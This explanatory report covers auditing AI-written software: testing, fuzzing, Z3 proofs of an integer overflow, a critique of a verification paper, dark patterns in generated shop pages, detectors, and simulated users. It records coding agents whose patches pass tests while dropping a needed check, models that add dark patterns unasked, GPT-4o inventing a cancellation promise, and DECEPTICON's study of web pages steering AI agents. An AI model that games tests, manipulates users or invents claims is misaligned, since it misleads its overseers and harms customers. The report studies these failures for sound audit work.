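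Unsafe code already in a project can also make a model's new code less secure. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 20 programming tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. With unsafe code nearby, the share of solutions that compiled and resisted the known attack was 25 to 49 percentage points lower, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The only functional check was whether the project compiled, so the experiment mainly measures security. An auditor who finds a weakness in old code should therefore test the new code for it too.

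### Random inputs and rare triggers

In property-based testing, a person states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. For the shop, the rule might be that no order has a negative total, or that exporting the product list and importing it again leaves it unchanged. Fuzzing also generates inputs, often malformed ones, but usually checks a simpler rule, that the program must not crash or hang. Special compiler settings can make a program crash when it writes outside its own memory, which exposes damage that would otherwise go unnoticed.

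Crashes are a convenient test oracle because detecting them doesn't require knowing the correct output. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) could classify 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in generated code because each came with a diagnostic message. They left out wrong outputs, which can be identified only by judging what the program was meant to do. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes will likewise miss a shop program that charges the wrong price without crashing.

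Generated inputs can be very effective when there is a good oracle. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) had Claude build test suites for 41 programming-contest problems and tried them on 63 faulty solutions that passed every official sample test. Claude's suites caught 95% of them, compared with 81% for the strongest existing suite. But contest problems have exact specifications, which most software lacks.

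Rare triggers are the main obstacle. If a fraction p of inputs sets off a fault and the tester tries n random inputs, then

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in a million triggers a fault, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take about three million tests. After release, ten million requests will trigger the fault about ten times.

If 10,000 random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million requests would produce 3,000 failures.

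All this assumes that the tests and the live requests come from the same mix of inputs. The faulty leap-year program is wrong for 75 of the years from 1 to 9999, so testing a thousand random years from that range would almost certainly expose the fault. Testing a million random years between 1901 and 2099 would not, because the program is correct for every year in that range. Attackers also break the assumption, because they look for the one input in a million that fails and send it on purpose.

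Many fuzzers improve their chances of finding a fault by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it. Suppose a fault lies behind a check for a particular four-byte code. A random guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. If the program compares one byte at a time, the fuzzer can detect when the first byte is right and move on to the next. It then needs at most 1,024 tries, or 256 per byte, provided it changes the right byte each time.

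### A second program as the oracle

If another program already does the same job, an auditor can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. This is differential testing, and the reference program is the oracle. The leap-year code could be compared with a standard calendar library. Comparing modernized Python code with the old version it replaces is a good way to catch silent changes of behaviour.

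Wang, Pradel and Liu compared patches by three coding agents with the human fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Their tool, PatchDiff, shows a language model both patches and the way the project's tests call the affected functions. The model then writes a test meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests behaved differently from the human fixes.

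One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy failed to create an ordinary point and wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy now accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test created such a point, which the human-written patch rejected.

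A vague problem description can allow both behaviours, so a difference is not always a fault. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. That rate alone would make about 8% of all passing patches wrong, and they estimate 11%. Yu and colleagues' 19.8% doesn't conflict with this estimate, because they used different agents and much more aggressive tests.

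Differential testing can't reveal a fault that both programs share. It also needs a reference program, which a new product like the shop usually lacks. A team can generate several versions and take the majority output, but versions with the same fault will produce the same wrong answer.

### Asking about every input at once

Formal verification treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and checks whether any value would break a stated rule. That rule, written as a formula, is the oracle.

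Suppose a program reserves memory for n items of 65,536 bytes each and stores the total as a 32-bit number. The largest such number is 4,294,967,295, and anything above it wraps round to zero and counts up again, as a car's odometer does. For 65,537 items:

65,537 × 65,536 = 4,295,032,832

4,295,032,832 − 4,294,967,296 = 65,536

The items need about 4.3 billion bytes, but the program reserves 65,536, enough for just one. It then writes the second item over whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who controls n may be able to use this to take over the program. Tests with ten or a hundred items would never reveal the bug.

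Z3, a widely used solver, can check for this directly. In plain notation, the question is:

```
n is any 32-bit number
needed   = n × 65536, computed in 64 bits
reserved = the lowest 32 bits of needed
Is there an n for which reserved < needed?
```

Z3 returns "sat", short for satisfiable, along with a witness, which is a value that makes the formula true, such as n = 65,537. Suppose the programmer then adds a check that rejects any n above 65,535. The formula gains the condition n ≤ 65,535, the largest possible product is 4,294,901,760, and Z3 returns "unsat". This proves that no permitted n can cause the overflow, without anyone having to test each value.

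The proof applies to the formula, which may not match the program. If another function already limits n, the witness is not a real attack. If the formula leaves out a step, "unsat" doesn't show that the program is safe. The proof also can't cover faults that no formula describes. Proving that the shop never overflows its memory doesn't rule out strangers reading each other's orders, or a ticked newsletter box.

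### What the 97.8% figure counts

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, April 2026) makes the best-known case for provers over scanners on AI-written code. Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 500 prompts each, on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling, and collected 3,500 programs. The models were mostly older or cheaper, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their tool, COBALT, searches the code for suspicious patterns, then turns some of the matches into formulas for the Z3 solver. It flagged 55.8% of the programs. Z3 produced witnesses for 1,055 findings, and the rest are pattern matches, much like Semgrep's.

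Blain and Noiseux compared COBALT with other tools on a smaller set of 250 programs. COBALT flagged 162 of them, and Z3 confirmed 90 (68 in C and 22 in Python). Six other tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL, together caught only two of the 90. Both came from a Semgrep rule against `strcat`, a C function that joins pieces of text without checking that the result fits. The rule flagged the call, not the overflow that Z3 had confirmed. The other 88 are the 97.8% that the tools "missed".

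But the 90 are COBALT's own findings, not every vulnerability in the 250 programs. They include only faults that COBALT's patterns can detect and its formulas can express, so 97.8% is not the tools' miss rate for vulnerabilities in general. On Firouzi and Ghafari's hand-labelled samples, CodeQL and Semgrep caught far more than 2.2% of the vulnerabilities.

Reversing the comparison shows the problem. Semgrep and another scanner, Bandit, flagged 19 of the 250 programs. According to the paper's totals, only 11 of these were among COBALT's 162. If the scanners' findings were the standard, COBALT would have missed eight of 19, or 42%, but that figure is an equally poor guide to its overall recall.

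A "proven" finding also may not be a real bug. For memory allocation, COBALT's formula lets n take any 32-bit value and multiplies in 32 bits. On most current computers, C would compute a typical expression of this kind, `n * sizeof(int)`, in 64 bits, so the product wouldn't wrap for a positive 32-bit n. Blain and Noiseux built working demonstrations for six of seven selected findings, which shows that some findings are real but not what share. They attribute the tools' misses to integer overflow, but this can't explain the 22 Python findings because ordinary Python integers never wrap.

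A narrower result still holds and is useful, namely that the scanners they tried have little or no coverage of overflow in memory allocation. This gap still matters with newer models. De Moura and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer-overflow faults among the newest models they tested, although its predecessor had almost none.

Blain and Noiseux, the founder and co-founder of Cobalt AI, recommend making formal verification a mandatory part of reviewing AI-written code in security-critical software. They have a commercial interest in the comparison, though they have released their data for others to check. Other research supports the broader claim that provers find many faults in generated C code. De Moura and colleagues cite a study in which Tihanyi and colleagues formally verified 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62% of them vulnerable.

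## Detecting dark patterns in generated interfaces

Scanners, attacks and provers all miss the pre-ticked newsletter box in the retailer's shop, because the box works exactly as coded. To find it, an auditor needs a catalogue of misleading designs and a way to compare the shop's screens with that catalogue.

### How the patterns get in

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) tested how easily dark patterns appear in generated interfaces when nobody asks for them. Twenty participants had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, build a product overview or a checkout for a fictitious shop. They then asked it in neutral words to serve a business goal, such as making a sale more likely. All 20 sites had at least one dark pattern, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. GPT-4 gave no warnings, and only four participants expressed concern about the results, so the person giving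 the instructions is a weak safeguard.

Every participant in that experiment pursued a business goal, so we can't tell from it what GPT-4 would have produced without one. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without business goals, asking four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) for 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a search panel, a cart and a form for cancelling a membership. A third of the prompts didn't specify whose interests to serve, a third listed nine business aims, such as maximising revenue and time on the site, and a third listed seven usability principles, such as clear feedback. Six attempts at each combination produced 1,080 components.

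The four designers who labelled them used a catalogue by Gray and colleagues, which merges 11 earlier lists into 65 patterns under five broad strategies. Interface interference uses the look or wording of a page to push people towards a choice. Forced action makes people do something extra, such as registering, before they can go on. Social engineering exploits peer pressure and predictable errors of judgement. Sneaking hides important facts or reveals them late. Obstruction makes an action harder than it needs to be.

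The designers found at least one dark pattern in 603 components (55.8%) and two or more in 330. The rate was 52.5% when the prompt mentioned no interests and 68.3% when it listed business aims. With usability principles in the prompt, the rate was 46.7%, but the drop from 52.5% could be due to chance.

The type of component mattered far more than the prompt. All 72 banners advertising deals had a dark pattern, as did 95.8% of membership sign-ups and 81.9% of both cancellation forms and account-creation forms. The rate was 6.9% for order tracking and 5.6% for search panels. An auditor with little time should start with promotions and with sign-up and cancellation forms. Rates varied less between models, from 46.3% (DeepSeek-V3) to 60.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). All four models have newer successors, whose rates may well differ.

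Interface interference made up 671 of the 1,061 instances. Many involved colour, such as a bright red button meant to create urgency. Others involved missing information, such as a privacy policy, which was absent from about two thirds of the membership sign-ups and half of the account-creation forms that collected personal data.

Chen and colleagues compared this mix with the human-made shops that Mathur and Acar surveyed in 2019. Social engineering, such as low-stock messages, made up 91% of instances in those shops and 14% in the generated components. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, because Mathur and Acar's software searched the text of pages, which will mostly miss a garish button or an absent privacy notice. Models may also really use visual pressure more than invented scarcity.

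### Asking for an honest design

The obvious remedy is to ask the model not to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues tried three versions of this request on two models and six types of component. The table shows how many of each model's 36 components still had a dark pattern.

| Added to the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 17 | 39 (54.2%) |
| Seven usability principles | 19 | 22 | 41 (56.9%) |
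| A request to avoid deceptive design | 17 | 18 | 35 (48.6%) |
| Six rules defining deception | 16 | 17 | 33 (45.8%) |
| Twelve human values | 11 | 17 | 28 (38.9%) |

Listing human values in the prompt worked best, possibly because the values gave the model goals and covered more issues than the other prompts. They included informed consent, privacy and helping users feel calm and in control. Listing privacy, for example, could lead a model to explain what a sign-up form does with an e-mail address.

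The evidence for a ranking is weak, however. Differences this large between the five prompts would arise by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21). All of the improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17, so a developer who wants to rely on such an instruction should test it on the model that will write the site. Even the best prompt left a dark pattern in 28 of 72 components, so someone still has to check for them.

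### Rules and screenshots

The first automatic detectors looked for fixed cues. Mansur, Salma and colleagues (2023), in *AidUI*, built one that needs only a screenshot, and it works in four steps:

1. A neural network looks for six kinds of icon that often accompany dark patterns, such as rating stars and switches in the "on" position. To train it, the researchers pasted 16 versions of these icons onto 1,020 app screens.
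2. Text-recognition software extracts each piece of text and its position.
3. The program compares each piece of text with phrase templates, such as "only [number] in stock". It also checks whether the text block is unusually dark or bright, and how its size compares with its neighbours'.
4. It combines the results into a score for each type of pattern, in which icons count for 20%, and reports at most two types per screen.

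Mansur and colleagues tested AidUI on 501 screenshots with 301 labelled dark patterns. Its precision was 0.66 and its recall 0.67. It did well on patterns with standard wording, such as countdown timers, of which it caught 86%. The retailer's box is a preselected choice, a harder type to detect, for which recall was 0.59. On the 12 website examples of this type, recall was only 0.50 and precision 0.38. One template for this type matches wording like "I agree to", but a ticked box labelled "Keep me posted" has the same effect without those words.

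These figures measure recall only for the dark patterns that AidUI targets, which are ten of the 27 types in its creators' taxonomy. The creators chose types whose cues fit on one screen. They left out, for example, the type in which a shop slips items into the customer's basket, because detecting it usually takes several screens and actions.

Other detectors of the period had similar gaps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, drew up a list of 68 types from 113 papers and checked eight detectors against it. Together the eight covered 31 types, and no single one covered more than 15. (This is a share of types, not of faults. If the 31 are the common ones, the detectors cover more than 46% of the dark patterns that people actually meet.)

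The data behind the detectors are just as uneven. The four public collections that Li and colleagues examined include only 30 of the 68 types. Low-stock messages and tiny close buttons have more than 600 examples each, while six types have fewer than ten. Patterns that span several screens are especially scarce because most collections consist of single images or pieces of text. A detector can therefore score well on these collections and still be unable to find a cancellation process that keeps returning customers to the same screens.

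### Models that read the screen

A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, doesn't need phrase templates. The auditor gives it a screenshot, definitions of the patterns and perhaps the page's code, then asks which patterns are present, which element is responsible and why. The definition of a preselected choice doesn't depend on particular words, so a ticked box labelled "Keep me posted" is no harder to detect than one labelled "I agree".

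Kocyigit and colleagues presented DeceptiLens in 2025. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) describes it as a tool that classifies static screens and produces a structured explanation for each classification. With the explanation, a person can quickly check a report against the screen and discard it if it is wrong. This helps with false alarms but not with missed patterns, which come with no explanation to check.

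*DECEPTICON* used a detector of this type to protect AI agents that shop and fill in forms on the web. A second model received the screenshot and page text, and named any dark pattern and the element responsible. The agent then received this report and an instruction to avoid that element. Without protection, the patterns steered the four agents in about 75% of attempts. The second model reduced this by an average of 28.6%. The patterns still worked about half the time, whether that figure means percentage points or a proportion of the original rate.

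Some agents received a warning and went ahead anyway, so that figure isn't the detector's miss rate. The results by category still suggest where this kind of detector is weak. It helped most with urgency messages and claims about what other customers are doing, which are stated in plain text. With misdirection, such as trick questions and misleading button sizes, agents did worse with the second model than with only definitions and examples in their own instructions.

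The benchmark could also measure detection directly. Of its 700 tasks, 600 take place on generated sites with a planted dark pattern, and each has a matching version without the pattern. Running a detector on both versions would measure its recall where the pattern is present and its false alarms where it is absent.

### Agents that go through the whole process

Some dark patterns appear only across a sequence of screens, so a detector has to go through the whole sequence. Sun and colleagues tested an agent that does this on the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law gives people the right to see what data a broker holds about them and requires brokers to provide a way to request it. A broker can discourage these requests by making the process tedious.

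The researchers took 456 brokers' sites from the state's register and picked 100 at random for human labelling. An annotator in California went through the request process on each, recorded the screen, and stopped just before submitting. For every suspected pattern, the annotators asked whether the site violated a reasonable expectation of clarity and simplicity and, if so, how this hindered the user. The same test works for the shop's ticked box. Most customers would expect to join a mailing list only if they ask to, but the box signs up anyone who overlooks it.

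The agent, which ran on GPT-5, followed the same route. It opened the broker's site, looked for the privacy policy, read how to make a request, and opened the form to reveal its fields. It recorded whether each of eight dark patterns was present and, if so, the path that led there, the element responsible, and the agent's reasoning. The software also saved screenshots, page code and video so a person could retrace every step.

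Sun and colleagues tried four sets of instructions. With definitions alone, the agent had a recall of 60.1% and a precision of 61.0%. When they also told it to act as a regulatory auditor, recall rose to 73.3% but precision fell to 49.9%, so it mostly became more likely to flag dark patterns, whether or not they were there. Worked examples raised precision to 79.9%, and examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 88.0%. Neither changed recall much, and it ended at 74.4%.

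The next table shows the agent's results with the best instructions, broken down by pattern. The fourth column shows how often the agent reported the pattern on the 356 sites without human labels. The last column gives that rate after correction with the formula used earlier for CodeQL (reported rate × precision ÷ recall).

| Pattern | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Reported (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
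| Visual distraction from the task | 100.0 | 84.0 | 20.0 | 17 |
| Added steps | 90.9 | 95.2 | 15.2 | 16 |
| Barriers, such as demands for ID | 85.7 | 91.3 | 48.6 | 52 |
| Links that lead somewhere unexpected | 76.2 | 94.1 | 25.2 | 31 |
| Information in the wrong place | 75.7 | 93.3 | 34.5 | 43 |
| Privacy mazes | 72.7 | 61.5 | 20.1 | 17 |
| Conflicting information | 71.0 | 95.7 | 20.1 | 27 |
| Hidden information | 40.5 | 85.0 | 21.1 | 44 |

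Hidden information is the clear outlier. According to the agent's reports, it affects about a fifth of sites, roughly as many as privacy mazes or visual distraction. After correction the figure is 44%, second only to barriers. A regulator who set priorities by the raw counts would put it well down the list because the agent is bad at finding it. (The correction assumes that precision and recall are the same on the unlabelled sites, which nobody has checked.)

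The agent may perform worse on new sites than it does in the table, because Sun and colleagues derived many of their worked examples from the same 100 sites on which they scored it. They also left out six patterns that appeared on fewer than 20 of those sites, so the agent's recall for rarer patterns is unknown.

The table also counts only sites where the agent finished the process, which it did on 87% of the labelled sites and 79% of the unlabelled ones. If the unfinished sites have as many dark patterns as the finished ones, and recall is also 74.4% on the unlabelled sites, the agent finds about 59% of the dark patterns on the unlabelled sites (0.79 × 74.4%). Its browser software reported success on 89% of the unlabelled sites, so an auditor who relied on those reports would have counted about 36 sites as fully checked when they weren't.

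### Why missing things are hard to find

A detector can report a countdown timer as soon as it finds one. To report a missing element, it needs a description of what the interface should contain and has to search everywhere the element might be. CodeQL had the same problem with the missing permission check.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples of hidden information, a section headed "California Privacy Rights" appears to list every way to make a request but omits one that the site describes elsewhere. An agent that stops at this section finds clear instructions and no sign of a problem. To detect the omission, it has to keep looking after it seems to have its answer, find the other method, and remember that the first section left it out. The information can also sit behind a link that doesn't look like one or in a collapsed menu, where even a full screenshot won't capture it until something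 opens the menu.

Patterns spread over several pages cause a related difficulty. In a privacy maze, each page holds part of the instructions and none looks suspicious alone. The agent's recall on mazes was similar to its recall on conflicting information, but more than a third of its maze reports were wrong, the worst precision in the table. Sun and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the model loses details of earlier pages as the software condenses its growing record of the session. Whether or not they are right, their suggested remedy is sensible: the agent opens every collapsible section, writes down the key facts from each page in a fixed form, and judges the process only at the end.

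A checklist helps a model detect omissions by specifying what an interface should contain. Chen and colleagues propose one for each risky type of component. A checklist for sign-up forms might ask whether the form says what happens to the data, offers a way out, and leaves every optional box empty by default. Having to answer each question keeps the model from overlooking a missing privacy policy just because nothing on the screen refers to it.

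The retailer's auditor also has advantages that Sun and colleagues lacked. They visited other companies' live sites, where CAPTCHAs and other security barriers caused about a quarter of the failed runs, and they chose not to submit any requests. The auditor can switch such barriers off in a test copy, list every page from the source code, and place an order and then try to cancel it. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle because the agent's runs averaged about $0.52 per site.

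### Letting a model fix the page

Some researchers skip detection and ask a model to rewrite the page. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, made 26 web pages, 22 with dark patterns and four without. They gave GPT-4o the code of each page with the instruction "Make that less manipulative" and fed each result back to the model, for ten rounds. They repeated this process five times per page.

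The third round gave the best results. By then GPT-4o had fully removed the manipulation in 45% of cases and partly removed it in another 24%, but in 16% it had broken the page. Sometimes it replaced one trick with another. When a page used guilt-inducing text to get visitors to accept notifications, the model quickly removed the text but often greyed out one of the buttons. It also reversed the meaning of a trick question and changed a product's size from XXL to XL.

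The researchers then wrote a longer prompt with 12 rules to prevent the errors they had seen. The new prompt fully removed the manipulation in 72% of cases and partly removed it in 19%. In 3%, the model broke the page, invented something or changed essential information. The improvement is probably somewhat inflated, since the rules came from mistakes on the same 26 pages and only one researcher rated the new results.

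Even a low rate of invented claims is a problem for a shop. On some pages, GPT-4o added that customers could cancel a subscription at any time, without being given that information. The addition makes the page look fairer, and a customer discovers that the promise is false only when she tries to cancel. An auditor should therefore compare the text before and after a repair and check every new statement about prices, rights and products.

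Schäfer and colleagues envisioned a browser tool to clean up other people's websites, so they tested only seven patterns, all fixable by changing the visible page. They excluded patterns such as forced registration, which may depend on the company's server. The retailer controls her server and could have a coding agent fix those too, but she can't infer from the 72% how often it would succeed.

### What counts as a dark pattern

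All these figures depend on human labels, and researchers don't agree on what they are labelling.

Definitions of dark patterns differ on whether intent is required. *DECEPTICON* treats an intention to deceive or manipulate as essential. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) also uses intent to separate deceptive patterns from ordinary bad design, which it attributes to inexperience. Mansur and colleagues include designs that mislead people by accident. The difference matters for generated pages because the retailer didn't intend to trick anyone, and it is far from clear what it would mean for the coding assistant to have intended it. By a strict definition, her ticked box might not be a dark pattern, yet it adds the same people to the mailing list as a deliberate one would. Effect is therefore a better test than intent when auditing for harm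 in use.

Chen and colleagues had each model explain its design to try to recover something like intent. They added this step after labelling 30 components and finding that appearance alone was often ambiguous. In one explanation, the model wrote that red was there to "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". In others, the models explained that a sign-up box would appear after a customer put something in the cart. If the box also had no close button, the designers labelled it forced registration.

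The models' explanations of their designs make the labels richer but also harder to reuse. An explanation may not give the real reason for a design, and asking for one could change what the model produces. A detector that receives only the finished page also lacks evidence that the designers had, so some of its misses would be unavoidable if it were scored against these labels.

Colour is probably the most debatable category. It accounts for 226 of the 1,061 instances, and many designers would call a red "Buy" button ordinary marketing. Without those instances, the share of components with a dark pattern would be between 35% and 56%, depending on how many of the affected components had no other pattern.

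Even when people agree that a design is deceptive, they may classify it differently. Mansur and colleagues classify the newsletter box as a "default choice". Schäfer and colleagues put preselected options under interface interference, while *DECEPTICON* puts preselected add-ons under sneaking. If a benchmark requires the right category as well as the right element, a detector can flag the box correctly and still be scored as missing it.

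Trained annotators disagree too. On their first 20 sites, Sun and colleagues' two annotators had an agreement of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.74 on the next 20, and one of them then labelled the remaining 60 alone. Some cases are hard because the same feature can protect or obstruct. A broker has good reason to check who is asking for personal data, but a demand for a face scan may be excessive. Chen and colleagues' annotators also disagreed a lot at first and reduced this by writing more detailed rules, but another team could write different rules and agree just as well.

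Disagreement between labelers limits how precisely detectors can be compared. Suppose two teams each find 50 dark patterns in the same shop, and 40 are on both lists. A detector that reproduced one team's list perfectly would have only 80% precision and recall against the other's. A gap of a few points between two detectors may therefore reflect whose labels they were tested on more than how well they detect dark patterns.

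An auditor can avoid some of the dispute by recording facts separately from judgements. A script can confirm on every release that the newsletter box is ticked when the page loads. A person has to decide whether that is acceptable, sometimes by applying the law. California, for example, doesn't allow companies to obtain consent through dark patterns. Once the retailer has decided that optional boxes must start empty, an ordinary test can check the rule with a clear pass or fail.

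### When every site looks alike

If many people build sites with the same few models, the sites may all start to look alike. Even a perfect detector would miss this possible harm, because no single page contains it.

*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed how this could happen. Vibe coding means describing a website in everyday language and letting a model write it. The researchers reviewed 63 articles and online posts about the practice and tried six popular tools. A typical request, such as "a playful website appealing to children", leaves the layout, the colours and much of the content open. The model fills these in from the conventions that dominate its training data. Changing the finished page takes effort and some idea of the alternatives, so many people will keep what they get.

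Japanese web design tends to favour pages dense with information. In one example, models produced a minimalist layout instead and gave Japanese cultural preference as the reason. An auditor checking that page would find clear text, working buttons and no tricks. She would notice the loss of local style only by comparing the page with what Japanese designers would have made, or with hundreds of other pages from the same tool.

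Shin and colleagues analyse risks but don't measure how similar generated sites are. To measure this, researchers could give the same varied briefs to several AI tools and to human designers, and compare the spread of layouts, colours and wording within each group. The same samples would show whether the tools are spreading the same dark patterns. All 72 deal banners in Chen and colleagues' study had at least one dark pattern, and if thousands of shops take their banners from a few models, customers will have trouble finding a shop without dark patterns.

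Shin and colleagues suggest slowing the tools down slightly by having the model state its assumptions and offer alternatives before it builds anything. The retailer might then have to choose whether the newsletter box starts empty or ticked, a choice her coding assistant never asked her to make.

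## Testing designs on simulated users

A dark-pattern detector judges an interface by its appearance. An auditor can also watch what happens to people who use the interface, but recruiting them takes time and money. A simulated user is a language model that plays a person using a product. An auditor can test an online shop on a thousand simulated users before it has any customers.

### How a simulated shopper works

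*UXAgent* (2025) describes a system that runs simulated users on live websites. The researcher writes one example persona, such as a mid-career marketing manager, and specifies the mix of ages, incomes and other traits. For each new persona, the software draws traits from that mix and has a language model write a matching description. The software also gives the model a randomly chosen earlier persona as an example, so that the personas don't all sound alike.

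Each persona gets a goal, such as buying a sofa, and a model operates the browser. Software reduces the page to its text and the elements a visitor can use. The model works in two parallel loops. The fast loop describes the page, updates a short plan and takes the next action, while the slow loop reflects on the session against the persona's goal. Both loops write to a shared memory, so the slow loop's reflections can change the fast loop's next plan without delaying its actions.

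The system logs each action a simulated user takes and the reason given for it. The researcher can replay a session as a video or interview the simulated user afterwards. Five user-experience researchers examined the data from 60 simulated users. They found it "very detailed" and unlike data from real people, but still helpful for improving a study. The system's creators intend it as a pilot before a study with people, not as a replacement for one.

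*Agent A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to compare two designs. In an ordinary A/B test, a company shows each visitor one of two versions at random and compares what the two groups do. Agent A/B divides simulated users between the versions, checks that the groups have similar personas, and compares their clicks, purchases and spending.

For the retailer's shop, an auditor could make two copies of the checkout, one with the newsletter box ticked by default and one with it empty. Every persona wants a blue mug and no marketing email. After the sessions, she counts the addresses on each copy's mailing list. She judges sign-ups against the persona's goal, so the goal has to include the email preference for her to tell unwanted sign-ups from welcome ones.

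Reading the code shows whether a checkbox is ticked by default, but not how many customers will overlook it. Simulated sessions could help estimate that number. They could also reveal that customers order twelve mugs when they mean to buy one, or give up on cancelling at the fourth screen, even if each screen looks acceptable by itself.

The results of a simulation depend heavily on what the model can see. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) criticises earlier simulators for reading page code without images. A model that works from text can read a pale grey "No thanks" link that customers would barely notice. The paper also notes that most of the research covers one task, buying a product, on one shopping site.

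### A thousand shoppers on Amazon

Lu and colleagues tried their system on Amazon's search filters, with 500 agents using the full list and 500 using a shortened one. The agents made 403 purchases with the full list and 414 with the shortened one. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, with a chi-squared value of 5.51, but the printed counts give about 0.8. If the two lists had the same effect on purchases, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

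The paper also reports that a parallel experiment with two million people gave results in the same direction. But its table has no human figures for the shortened list, and a random guess would get the direction right half the time.

The table compares people and agents on the full list. People averaged 16 actions and 6.4 searches per session, while agents averaged six actions and 1.4 searches. Yet agents made more purchases per session (0.81 against 0.62). This matters for an audit because a customer who browses a shop sees more of its banners and special offers than an agent that goes straight to the checkout.

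With about 4,800 agents per design, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size Lu and colleagues saw. But adding agents reduces only random error, so if the agents differ systematically from people, the result will still be wrong.

### Simulated customers against real ones

The most thorough comparisons of simulated and real users come from customer service, where an AI agent answers a customer in a chat. In the benchmark τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or return an order. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 tasks. The service agent was always GPT-5.2.

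Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator resembled people on a scale of 0 to 100, averaging six measures that included style, reactions to errors and how often the agent succeeded. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

The simulators were more uniform and more cooperative than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to give their details at the start, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. This made the agent's job easier. It failed in 36.4% of tasks with people but in as few as 22.2% with simulators, so an audit using the simulator with the lowest failure rate would undercount failures by about 39%.

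Simulators often gave higher ratings than human customers did, too. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human customers, its overall scores were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. Simulated customers' satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether real customers will be satisfied.

Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Instructions based on the observed differences between simulated and real users made GPT-5-mini more like people in some ways, but its total score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small trial. Models can also be trained specifically for this task, an approach that *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) pursues for interfaces. However, the four models in Zhou and colleagues'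 comparison that were already trained to imitate people scored only 47 to 67.

The error also depends on who the customer is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the service agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from zero to five successes in five simulated runs, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 33.4% with those aged 55 and over.

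An average can hide errors that cancel out, so Seshadri and colleagues also measured the gap between simulated and real success at each difficulty level. The mean gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The largest gap was 21.6 points, for AAVE speakers aged 35 to 54. Outside the United States, the study covered only people under 35. In that age group, the gap was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and AAVE speakers, 17.6 for Nigerians, 15.6 for Kenyans and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

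Part of every gap is probably an artefact, because a task that failed five times in a row partly through bad luck will tend to go better next time, whoever the customer is. But all the groups drew on the same 18 tasks, so this can't easily explain the differences between groups. A shop could serve its simulated customers well and still fail many real ones, with the failures concentrated in particular groups.

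The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations but only 24% of the human ones, where the customer was usually the source of the problem. Real customers misunderstand things and leave things out, and a good design has to cope with that. An audit will seldom test this if its simulated customers follow instructions closely.

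### Digital twins and design rankings

A simulated user might resemble people more closely if it copied a particular person. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then built a "digital twin" of each from survey answers and shopping behaviour. Each twin repeated the two tasks its human counterpart had done.

The twins held conversations of similar length but took different routes through the site and clicked on more recommendations. A twin chose the same product as its original in only 1.3% of cases, though a person who shopped twice might not choose the same product either. The agreement score of 0.9 on whether to buy at all is weak evidence that the twins behave like people, because every participant bought something and a script that always bought would have scored at least as well.

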